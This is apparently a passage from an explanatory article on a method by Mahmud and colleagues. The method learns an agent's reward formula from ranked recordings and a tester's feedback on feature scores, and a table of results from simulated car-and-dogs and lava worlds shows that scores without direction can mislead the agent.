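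R is a possible reward formula, D is the set of ranked recordings, and C is the set of the tester's judgements. P(R) is how plausible the formula was at the start, and P(D | R) is high if the formula gives the better recording in each pair a higher score. In the simplest version, P(C | R) is zero for any formula that conflicts with the tester's judgements, so each judgement can rule out some formulas. Under ideal conditions, each comparison halves the number of remaining formulas, so seven would remove about 99 per cent of them. Mahmud and colleagues used 64 comparisons for simple formulas and 256 for complex ones in their main experiments.

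The method was tested in five simulated worlds. The table shows the average penalty in two of them, one with the car and the dogs and the other with a robot that had never encountered lava in training.

| Average penalty (lower is better) | Dogs | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 4.19 | 7.72 |
| With feedback on scores that show direction | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| With feedback on scores that show only size | 15.6 | 5.50 |
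| Agent that knows the true reward | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The agents came very close to the best possible result when they got feedback on scores that showed whether a feature raised or lowered the reward. When the scores showed only how strong the influence was, the agent could learn that dogs mattered without learning whether to stop for them, and the car did much worse than with no feedback.

Mahmud and colleagues report no trial with human testers, and their method assumes that the tester's feedback is accurate. The result for scores without a direction still applies directly to feature lists, which often rank features by size alone.
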